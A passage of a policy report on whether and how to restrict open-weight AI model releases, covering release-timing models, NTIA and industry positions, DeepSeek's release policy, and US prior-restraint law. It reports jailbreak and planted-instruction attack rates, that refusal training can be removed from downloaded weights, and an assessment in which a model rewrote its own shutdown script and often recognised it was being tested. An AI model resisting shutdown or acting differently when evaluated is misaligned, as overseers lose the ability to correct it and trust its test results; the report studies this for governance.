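Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But a foreign company might publish a similar model and supply both groups on the same day. Suppose that such releases arrive at a rate of 0.70 a year and that attackers also have a private route, such as theft, at a rate of 0.25. Each group's overall rate is then the same as in the baseline, but the chance that only attackers have the capability after a year falls from about 30% to about 11%. That is the most dangerous situation in the model, so assuming independence can make withholding look worse for defenders than it is.

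The constant rate is also doubtful, because a substitute is unlikely to appear the day after a breakthrough and becomes more likely as rivals catch up. If one were certain to arrive at exactly six months, defenders with a deployment rate of 2 would have a 63% chance of finishing first, and extending the window beyond six months would gain them nothing. The formula also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, although outsiders gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

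Access in Commey's model is all or nothing, but a real substitute may be good enough for one task and not for another. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short hacking tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack on a company network. Hardware also limits access. The developer of Kimi K3, another open model, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which rules out most small defenders and most opportunists.

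The model's treatment of catastrophe is its weakest part for decisions about biological weapons. Commey has the analyst choose a number for the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights. The baseline value for weights with safeguards is 0.38. Raising it above about 0.73, with everything else unchanged, would make controlled access better than immediate release. Officials can't use data to determine which value is closer to the truth, so two people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe will get different answers from the same equations.

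### What a regulator could measure

Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured and recommends estimating them separately for each group. Measuring some of them would require only time and cooperation, but others may remain impossible to measure.

| Quantity | What a regulator could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' time to a substitute | Test open and foreign models on the specific capability | Secret programmes and undetected theft |
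| Defenders' time to a substitute | Survey hospitals, utilities and software maintainers | Whether they would use it well |
| Deployment rate | Record when defenders get access, write a patch and install it | Systems whose owners report nothing |
| Legitimate work that safeguards block | Require providers to report refusals and the time needed to overrule them | Work that people never attempt |
| Opportunists whom release would enable | Track prices, hardware needs and abuse of hosted accounts | How many people the safeguards deter |
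| Catastrophic loss | Collect and publish expert estimates | The true probability |

The deployment rate is probably the best place to start, because defenders have good reason to record their own repairs. Prices are also easy to track. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

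A regulator should be careful about leaving these estimates to the developer, who could choose figures that favour its own business. A company that sells hosted access earns more when nobody can download its model, while one that wants its model to become an industry standard gains from giving it away.

Commey suggests ending a head start when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a fixed date. He also suggests that the developer review its decision if a comparable foreign model appears, if running costs fall sharply, or if the defenders fail to install what they promised.

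## Should the release of open-weight models be restricted?

Commey's four policies are options for a developer, but a government has to decide whether to leave the choice to the developer, attach conditions to it, or forbid some releases. The companies on both sides of the dispute accept the open release of harmless models. They disagree about models that might help with a serious attack, including who should judge the danger and whether a government could stop such a model from spreading.

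### Watching before restricting

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the American president on communications policy, recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet. It thought the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares restriction with monitoring and promoting openness.

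Monitoring would give the government time to hire people who can test models. It could then act against a model that proved dangerous without taking the others away from researchers and small businesses. Restrictions could slow safety research and drive developers abroad, and would leave much of the risk in place if other countries kept publishing open-weight models. NTIA conceded that monitoring also has drawbacks. Officials would need information from the developers of closed models as well as open ones, and a badly run programme could spend public money without preventing much harm.

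NTIA also warned against poorly targeted rules. Its study covered models with about 10 billion parameters or more, but people make sexual images of children with much smaller ones. The agency cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, whose versions ranged from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, as an example of the sizes involved. A rule with a 10-billion-parameter cutoff would therefore have exempted the kind of model with the clearest record of harm.

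Monitoring works only if officials get a warning before the weights are public. They usually get one because dangerous abilities tend to appear in closed models first, but the warning has become shorter. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between closed and open models on hacking tasks at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven in 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If an agency needed nine months to study a new ability and write a rule, the rule would have arrived between one month early and three months late under the 2025 gap, but two to five months late under the 2026 gap. An agency that still wants to wait for evidence should therefore prepare its tests and legal powers in advance.

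Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Their growth has made NTIA's worry about other countries more serious, and it counts against a restriction that only the United States adopts.

### The case for leaving open models alone

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter in which Nvidia and 24 other organisations asked Washington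 to avoid premature restrictions. By 27 July dozens of companies had signed it, according to Axios.

According to Fortune (2026), the signatories argued that open models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI, stop a few firms from controlling it, and improve security because more researchers can look for faults. In the version Microsoft (2026) published, they added that customers don't want to depend on a single supplier or lose the knowledge they have built up.

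The argument about competition is the better of these. Any firm with servers can host an open model, so hosts have to compete on price, and a customer who dislikes one host can move the same model to another. The argument about security is weaker, because a researcher who finds a fault can't correct the copies people have already downloaded.

Many of the signatories also had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models, and several others sell computing or build products on open models. Google and OpenAI signed too, although they mostly sell access to closed models. But The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights.

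The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants the government to encourage open releases rather than just permit them. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats without being sued for collusion. One such threat is distillation, or training a model to imitate another model's answers. Under the institute's proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American models instead of turning to Chinese ones.

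The institute admits that few models would be suitable. They would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals could copy the laboratory's best work. The release schedule could also conflict with the evaluation. If a laboratory promised a model for March and the model failed its evaluation in February, the laboratory would have to miss the date or publish something weaker, which customers might ignore. The proposal is most useful for abilities that have little to do with weapons or hacking, such as translation, where a model can improve without becoming more dangerous.

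The institute argues in part that Chinese models are less secure. It cites a 2025 evaluation by an American government centre, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted these attacks at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model easy to hijack.

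The institute suggests that China may have made its models easy to jailbreak on purpose. A simpler explanation is that safety training costs money and DeepSeek spent less on it. Resistance to hijacking protects businesses that use the model honestly, but resistance to jailbreaks does much less to stop a criminal who has the weights and can train the refusals away.

### The same tests for every powerful model

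Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, wherever it came from and whether or not people could download it. Less powerful models from start-ups and researchers could be exempt, he wrote.

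Amodei's case for testing rests mainly on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic and its rivals can see from their own records that people already try to misuse closed models for both. Open models also help defenders, but Amodei thinks this helps little in biology, where a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. The same difference between software patches and vaccines made the bird flu papers hard to judge. His argument supports strict tests more strongly in biology than in software, where defenders can sometimes act within days.

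Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He opposed a ban because the people he worried about were unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. The Decoder adds that he has also warned about his own company's models, which makes his position at least consistent.

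Amodei's answer addresses bans but not the whole charge, because compulsory tests could also favour Anthropic. A $2 million test would be a minor expense for a company that spends $500 million on training a model, but a serious one for a company that spends $6 million. A government could reduce this advantage by paying for the tests or exempting weaker models, and by giving the testing to a body that doesn't sell AI. Officials can judge the proposal by what the tests would find and what they would cost, whatever Amodei's motives.

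Voluntary testing has been patchy. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes developers for judging their own releases by internal standards that keep changing. Within weeks of one developer's evaluation of an open model, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the rest may have been harmless, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' judgment.

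Even if every model takes the same test, the result can depend on how the model is released. In November 2026 Concordia AI, the safety organisation that worked with Z.AI on its risk framework, published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. It compares the model with and without guardrails, the outer filters that a hosting company can run around it. In the relevant cases, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The model often recognised that it was taking this sort of test, so neither figure reliably predicts its behaviour in ordinary use. But the difference suggests how much can depend on software that a person running their own copy can leave out.

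The guardrails also made the model safer under attack, by 18 to 47 points on a 100-point scale depending on the subject, and helped most with biology. A government could therefore reasonably approve the hosted version of a model and refuse the download. This would reflect a real difference in what an attacker gets, though developers of open models will see it as discrimination. The government would have to test the hosted version just as harshly, with determined attempts to jailbreak it, or the comparison would unfairly favor companies like Anthropic.

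### Widening access in tiers

A developer can widen access to a model gradually instead of keeping it closed for ever or publishing it on the first day. In a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues propose widening access in tiers, with the developer showing that each step is safe before taking the next. They want openness to follow from demonstrated safety rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Anthony Barrett similarly recommended to NTIA in 2024 that developers start with controlled access and publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm.

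Releasing a model in tiers lets a developer learn from a smaller release while it can still change its mind. But hosted use provides only limited evidence. If 100,000 people use a hosted model and careful monitoring finds no serious misuse, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 users would seriously misuse it under those conditions. If a million people then download the model, that rate still allows for up to 30 people who would seriously misuse it.

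The true number could be much higher, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a monitored account and wait until they can download the model. The hosted trial also leaves the safeguards in place, so it can't show what happens when users remove them. A developer that wants to publish the weights needs to test an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, as well as host the model for a few months with little sign of misuse.

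People who favour open release can also object that nobody can prove a model safe, so a developer or regulator could always demand one more test. A workable scheme would have to state in advance which test results are good enough and let developers publish any model that achieves them, even if some uncertainty remains.

### What a ban could stop

A compulsory test needs a consequence for failure. If a test shows that a model could help a novice spread a disease, a government that only publishes the result tells would-be attackers which model to download. This is the best argument for banning the release of models that fail. NTIA's option to restrict weights would have allowed such a ban, along with milder measures such as export controls or licences for firms that receive the weights. NTIA thought targeted rules, such as rules for models trained on biological data, would probably cost less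 than broad ones.

A ban on models that fail a review would depend on what the model can do, unlike the ban on Chinese models that Washington was considering in July. A ban on Chinese models would stop American companies from using a harmless Chinese model but do nothing about a dangerous American one.

A restriction would be easiest to enforce against a domestic developer before release, because regulators can locate the developer and nobody else has a copy. Enforcement gets much harder after release because others can copy the model quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, fills about 500 gigabytes. A server with a 10-gigabit connection can copy that in under seven minutes, although a home connection a hundredth as fast would need about 11 hours. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of how long copies last. People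 discovered after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and it still circulates widely although its original distributor took it down.

A national government can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. It can forbid its own citizens to use the model, but a criminal will ignore the ban and download the model from a foreign site. A hospital will obey, and might lose a tool it could run on its own computers.

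That objection is strong against a ban on use, but it doesn't show that partial enforcement is worthless. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from a major site a real barrier for casual misusers. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a banned model, and 50 of them are determined enough to find a copy wherever it is. If taking it off the main sites stops 60% of the other 950, or 570 people, 430 still get it. For sexual deepfakes, if each person would do about the same harm, the ban prevents 57% of it. For attacks on power grids, a determined attacker might do 100 times as much harm as a casual one, so stopping the same 570 people would prevent less than 10% of the harm.

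Hosting platforms could help restrict releases. Hugging Face could hold a powerful new model until the developer supplied test results, while few or no copies existed. It could also block exact copies of a banned model by comparing their hashes, which act as digital fingerprints. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and people often alter models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 151,000 derivatives on the site. A platform would have to trace which models descend from a banned one, and some uploaders would lie about where their models came from.

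Cloud companies have more power over the largest models, since few people own enough hardware to run them. Amazon and Microsoft offer open models to their customers, as do specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks. These companies could refuse to run a banned model and check the identity of anyone renting a large group of processors. Such measures would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service or a small model that runs on a laptop. They would also require cloud companies to know what their customers are running, which removes some of the privacy that makes open models attractive. A rule limited to the largest clusters would intrude on far fewer people.

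### The change among Chinese developers

Opponents of restriction often assume that Chinese companies will publish their best models whatever anyone else does. This looked right in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot AI had just published Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle, even for the strongest models. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* quotes the remark from Russian retellings, so the exact words are uncertain.

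Later that year, some Chinese developers became more cautious. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models that were less able to help with cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian article. Whether this protects anyone depends partly on whether the companies removed the underlying knowledge or only trained the models to refuse hacking requests, since attackers can easily undo that training.

On 3 December DeepSeek published its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which sets conditions for future releases. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. A model with mediocre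 overall scores can therefore face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outer safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee; the company also considers a phased release |
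| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same analysis has to document a sufficient margin of safety, and the committee has to approve |

In DeepSeek's policy, a red line is a level of risk that the company considers unacceptable. If an L3 model lacks the required margin, the company can delay it, limit some of its abilities or publish a different version, Inc. Russia reports. The policy treats hosted access and downloads as separate decisions, so approval to run a model on DeepSeek's servers doesn't allow the company to publish the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek says it remains committed to open models, and that it has not named any model it will withhold.

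TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test it without the filters used on DeepSeek's own service, because other people could run it that way. This is a clear improvement on testing only the public chatbot. But unlike OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it doesn't show what people could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

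DeepSeek will largely judge itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, and the people who test models must be independent of those who manage releases. DeepSeek will release future models with a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing them. But the red lines depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. The company also hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, so outsiders might be unable to check how narrowly a model passed.

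The levels also depend on what other companies have already published. If a rival released a model past DeepSeek's red line for hacking, DeepSeek could then build a slightly weaker model that would count as L1 and need no red-line analysis, even if it was also past the line. Judging releases only by marginal risk has this weakness, which DeepSeek could fix by applying its red lines at every level.

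Comparing only models' abilities also overlooks the hardware they need. Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised processors, so a somewhat weaker model that ran on one laptop would be L1 but could give many more people help with hacking. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was below the best open models in every risk area tested, so it would probably count as L1. The same evaluation found that the model could help users find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack by itself.

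The policy is still evidence that a leading Chinese developer may hold back a dangerous model without an order from the US government. That makes restrictions elsewhere less futile, but only if other developers do the same. If five companies could each release an equally dangerous model, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

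## When may the law stop publication before any harm?

DeepSeek can choose not to release its own models, but a government that orders someone else not to publish has to defend the order in court. American judges almost never allow such an order against ordinary speech or writing. They have been more willing to allow limits on computer code, because code can perform tasks as well as explain them. No American court appears to have decided how to treat model weights.

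### What an American government has to prove

A prior restraint is a government order that stops a publication before it appears. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, US courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties imposed afterwards. If a government prosecutes a publisher after publication, a jury can read the article and consider what harm it did. A prior restraint prevents the public from seeing what it has lost, and officials may never find out that their fears were wrong. The publisher also has to stay silent during the court case, even if it eventually wins.

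In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for facts such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In June 1971, the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the government tried to stop it on national security grounds. Lower courts halted publication for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *New York Times v. United States* that the government had not justified the restraint.

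All nine justices wrote separate opinions, so the case left no agreed test. Lawyers most often quote Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which one colleague joined. Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

The word "surely" in Stewart's test matters a great deal for AI, because most predictions about AI misuse concern severe but unlikely harm. If officials think a paper has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, the same as for a paper certain to lead to 1,000. But a court applying the test would probably allow the first paper to be published, because it would most likely lead to no attack.

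### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government won one of the few such cases. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, using what he said were unclassified sources. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the court issued a temporary order on 9 March and a longer injunction on 26 March, covering only the technical passages.

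Robert Warren, the federal judge in the case, thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industry and many skilled scientists. As an example of a dead end, he cited French physicists who left an elementary idea out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction in the late 1930s. Other nuclear physicists missed the mistake for about a year. Shevlane and Dafoe would put such a nation in their "Goldilocks zone", because it could use the knowledge but not yet discover it.

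Warren also explained why he was not bound to follow the Pentagon Papers decision. Those papers described events that were at least three years old, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. In this case, Congress had passed a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act, against disclosing nuclear weapons data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom in a way people could repair later, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

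This "disparity of risk" is a serious argument, but it needs a limit. Without one, a judge could use it to ban almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Warren limited it by examining what the article added to public knowledge and by leaving its political argument alone. He also offered the two sides a panel of mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

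The secret became public despite the injunction. According to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. According to the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because it believed the article's three key concepts were already public. Warren gave at least part of his answer in a classified opinion that the magazine's editors could not read.

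The government dropped the case after a newspaper published another letter explaining the secret. An appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, about eight months after the first order. No higher court decided whether Warren had been right, so his ruling does not bind other courts. The order delayed the article, but it also gave other people a reason to look for the same facts, as the British ban on *Spycatcher* later did.

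### Code as speech and as a tool

In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence before anyone could post certain encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules because he wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and another program then turns it into object code, which a computer can run.

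In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California sided with Bernstein because cryptographers used source code to explain ideas and check one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and said that source code in general was protected as speech, like a musical score that only musicians can read. The court still thought the government could regulate code for what it does if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a rule serve an important interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

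*Universal v. Corley* (2001) concerned the publisher of a hacker magazine who had posted code for unlocking DVDs. The judges said that code one programmer sends to another can be protected speech, but an instruction to a computer never is. A single file could therefore be both, depending on whether a programmer read it or a computer ran it. The judges upheld a law against distributing the unlocking code because the law applied to what the code did.

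The longest of these disputes involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files down under arms-export rules, and the two sides settled in 2018. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who were not licensed manufacturers. The company sued. It now screens website visitors and refuses files to most people in New Jersey.

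Defense Distributed lost an appeal in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose or use. Robbing a bank is not speech, even though it might teach somebody how to rob banks. A law against spreading ransomware is not unconstitutional merely because programmers wrote the ransomware. She also compared code to an aeronautical chart, which an earlier court had treated as a technical product like a compass, unlike a book about mushrooms.

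Under her test, a judge has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for, and what it communicates. The court did not decide whether the gun files pass. The company had not clearly explained what its various files did or expressed, and it declined a chance to add the details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection. That reading is generous, since the company lost, but the court did accept that some code is covered.

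Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates, even if the code shows no further sign of expression. It argues that the appeals courts now disagree on this question. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). As of 2 December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

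### Two orders against security researchers

Courts have also stopped computer scientists from describing flaws in ordinary commercial products. In *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), Boston's transit authority sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who planned to speak about weaknesses in the authority's fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. On 9 August, the day before the talk, a federal judge ordered them not to share information that would help anyone get around the fare system's security. The order was due to last ten days.

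The students cancelled the talk, but the conference had already given attendees the slides. The transit authority had also attached the students' confidential report, which contained details the slides left out, to its public court filings. On 19 August a second judge refused to extend the order. He doubted that the computer-crime law behind the lawsuit applied to giving a talk, as opposed to sending harmful code to a computer. The transit authority later dropped the case and agreed to work with the students on the flaws.

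*Volkswagen v. Garcia*, in the High Court of England and Wales, lasted much longer. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting without the right key. They had warned the chip's maker months earlier and planned to present their paper in August 2013. In June the court issued an interim injunction against publishing the secret algorithm. The judge thought that the researchers had taken the algorithm from software whose makers had probably obtained it improperly, and that publishing it would help car thieves.

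The researchers would not publish the paper without the algorithm, so it did not appear in 2013. They published it in August 2015, after negotiations, with one sentence removed. English law made the order easier to get, because the court had to find only that Volkswagen was likely to win at trial, not that publication would surely cause a disaster. Delay also had a practical reason, because the flaw was in chips in the cars and keys, and owners could not fix it by downloading a patch. But the two years helped only if manufacturers used them to replace the system, and a thief could still study the software where the researchers had found the algorithm.

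### A talk, a paper, a service and a file of weights

These cases give some idea of how an American court might treat Sieve, the imaginary model that finds software flaws.

| What the company wants to do | How a court would probably see it | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Give a talk about what Sieve can do | As speech, which the government could stop only in an extreme case | Whether working attack code shown on a slide is part of the speech |
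| Publish a paper on how to train Sieve | As speech, including source code that explains the method | Whether a danger from AI could justify a restraint |
| Offer Sieve as a hosted service | As a product, though one that produces text people want to read | Whether a safety test regulates what Sieve does or what it says |
| Publish Sieve's weights | As mainly a tool, under Krause's test | Whether sharing weights for research makes them expressive |

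The law therefore protects the talk most, which helps an attacker least. But it also protects the training method, which could help a well-funded laboratory build its own Sieve. Judges look mainly at whether somebody is communicating an idea, while security officials care about who could use it. A government could restrict the weights but have no power to restrict the paper explaining how to make them.

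The most important open question is whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. They argue that engineers write and discuss algorithms, whereas nobody uses trillions of separate numbers to express an idea to somebody else. They compare the weights to object code, which they say the court in *Bernstein* refused to protect. Krause disagrees with that reading, noting that the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it. She adds that the court in *Corley* treated even object code as protected when one programmer sent it to another.

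The older cases therefore support the comparison less than Mark and Scher suggest. Krause's ruling, five months after their paper, supports it more, because most people download weights to run them. A developer could reply that some research on how models work is impossible without the weights. Since Krause's test depends on the particular use, a judge might protect a transfer to a university laboratory and still let the government stop the company from posting the same file for everyone. Even if weights were speech, the government could still argue, as it did in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the weights do.

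### Export controls and published information

Export controls also act in advance, by requiring a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most of these controls, generally excludes anything already published, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Books and scientific papers therefore generally don't need an export licence.

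Under the exclusion, a company might need a licence to email a controlled file to one foreign customer, but not to put the same file online for the whole world. The government can make exceptions. For example, a 2020 rule keeps some gun files under control even when they are online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer. The exclusion for other published software is therefore partly a policy choice, though an exception for material that counted as speech would face a First Amendment challenge.

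In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time, under a new category called ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B had used about 3.8 × 10^25, or 38% of that amount. The rule did not cover published weights. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, because a foreign government would have little reason to steal a model worse than one it could download.

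The bureau said that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Its exclusions were logical, but they weakened the rule as open models improved. If the best open model could do 80% of what the best closed one could, the rule would cover only closed models above that level. A developer could also avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole framework and told officials not to enforce it. By then, no court had considered whether a licence requirement for weights was constitutional.

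### Approving models and classifying research

Mark and Scher, who work at two organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, consider how Congress could write a law that survives in court. They examine two policies. Under approval regulation, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before training it, offering access to it or publishing its weights, somewhat as a drug company must get approval before selling a medicine. Under research classification, the government could declare some AI research secret even if a private company had done it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons.

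They think approval regulation has the better chance. If courts treated it as a restriction on speech at all, it would be an administrative prior restraint, the category that includes permits for parades and licences for cinemas. Courts can accept these if the government sets clear standards, decides promptly, allows an appeal to a judge and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. For example, the agency would have to tell the company in advance which test results would block Sieve, decide within a fixed period such as 60 days, and defend a refusal in court.

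A fair procedure might not be enough if the tests concern the content of a model's output. A rule against producing instructions for a biological weapon restricts speech based on its subject, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher find support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. The case supports their argument about how certain the harm must be, but it concerned people working directly with known groups, while a developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them.

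Classifying research would be much harder to defend. If a professor tried to publish a classified training method, the government would have to ask a judge to stop her, and would face something like Stewart's test. In 1979 everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that AI can cause real harm, but a judge would still ask how the professor's paper would lead to a disaster, and how soon.

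Both policies would need a new law from Congress, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major powers that Congress has not clearly given them. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, which is probably the more serious problem. If an agency took a year to revise its tests, it might judge a new model by the dangers of the previous one, and a developer waiting for an answer could argue that the decision was not prompt.

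### The free-speech objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that developing and using AI involves many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects. It objects that the executive can already block a model, as in the 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without publishing its reasons, meeting a fixed threshold or giving the company a way to appeal. A president could call a model dangerous when his real objection was to its politics or to the company's refusal to cooperate, and the public could not check his claim.

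After Krause's ruling, a court might not treat every part of an AI model as speech, but Cato's objection to secret decisions would still apply. An official who blocked a model to punish its developer's political views would violate the First Amendment even if the weights were only a tool. The developer would have trouble proving that motive if the government never had to explain its decision. A 2018 law also exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review that applies to federal agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

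Cato wants firmer limits on the government, while Mark and Scher want the government to be able to stop dangerous releases. The procedure Mark and Scher describe would meet much of Cato's complaint, because officials would have to publish their standards and justify each refusal to a judge. Some of the record would have to stay secret, since an agency could not safely publish the attack instructions that made a model fail. A judge could read those in private, as Warren read the secret evidence in 1979, but the developer's lawyers would also need to see them to challenge the decision properly.

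## How did the US government restrict AI models in 2026?

In 2026 the US government appears to have issued only one binding order cutting off access to AI models, and it withdrew that order after 18 days. Otherwise officials relied on requests, a review scheme that companies could decline, and voluntary promises. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so officials used existing powers and persuasion.

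| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | The White House refuses to let Anthropic widen access to Claude Mythos Preview | No public rule |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up government review of models before release | Voluntary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before foreign nationals can use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Compulsory, with criminal and civil penalties |
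| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again | Partly relaxes the compulsory order |
| 26 June | OpenAI says it will release its next models to a small group first | Government request |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic makes commitments in return |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the review framework is final | Voluntary, with a secret text |
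| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord | Voluntary |
| 3 December | The signatories set dates for hiring auditors and adopting internal controls | Voluntary |

### Refusing to widen access to Mythos

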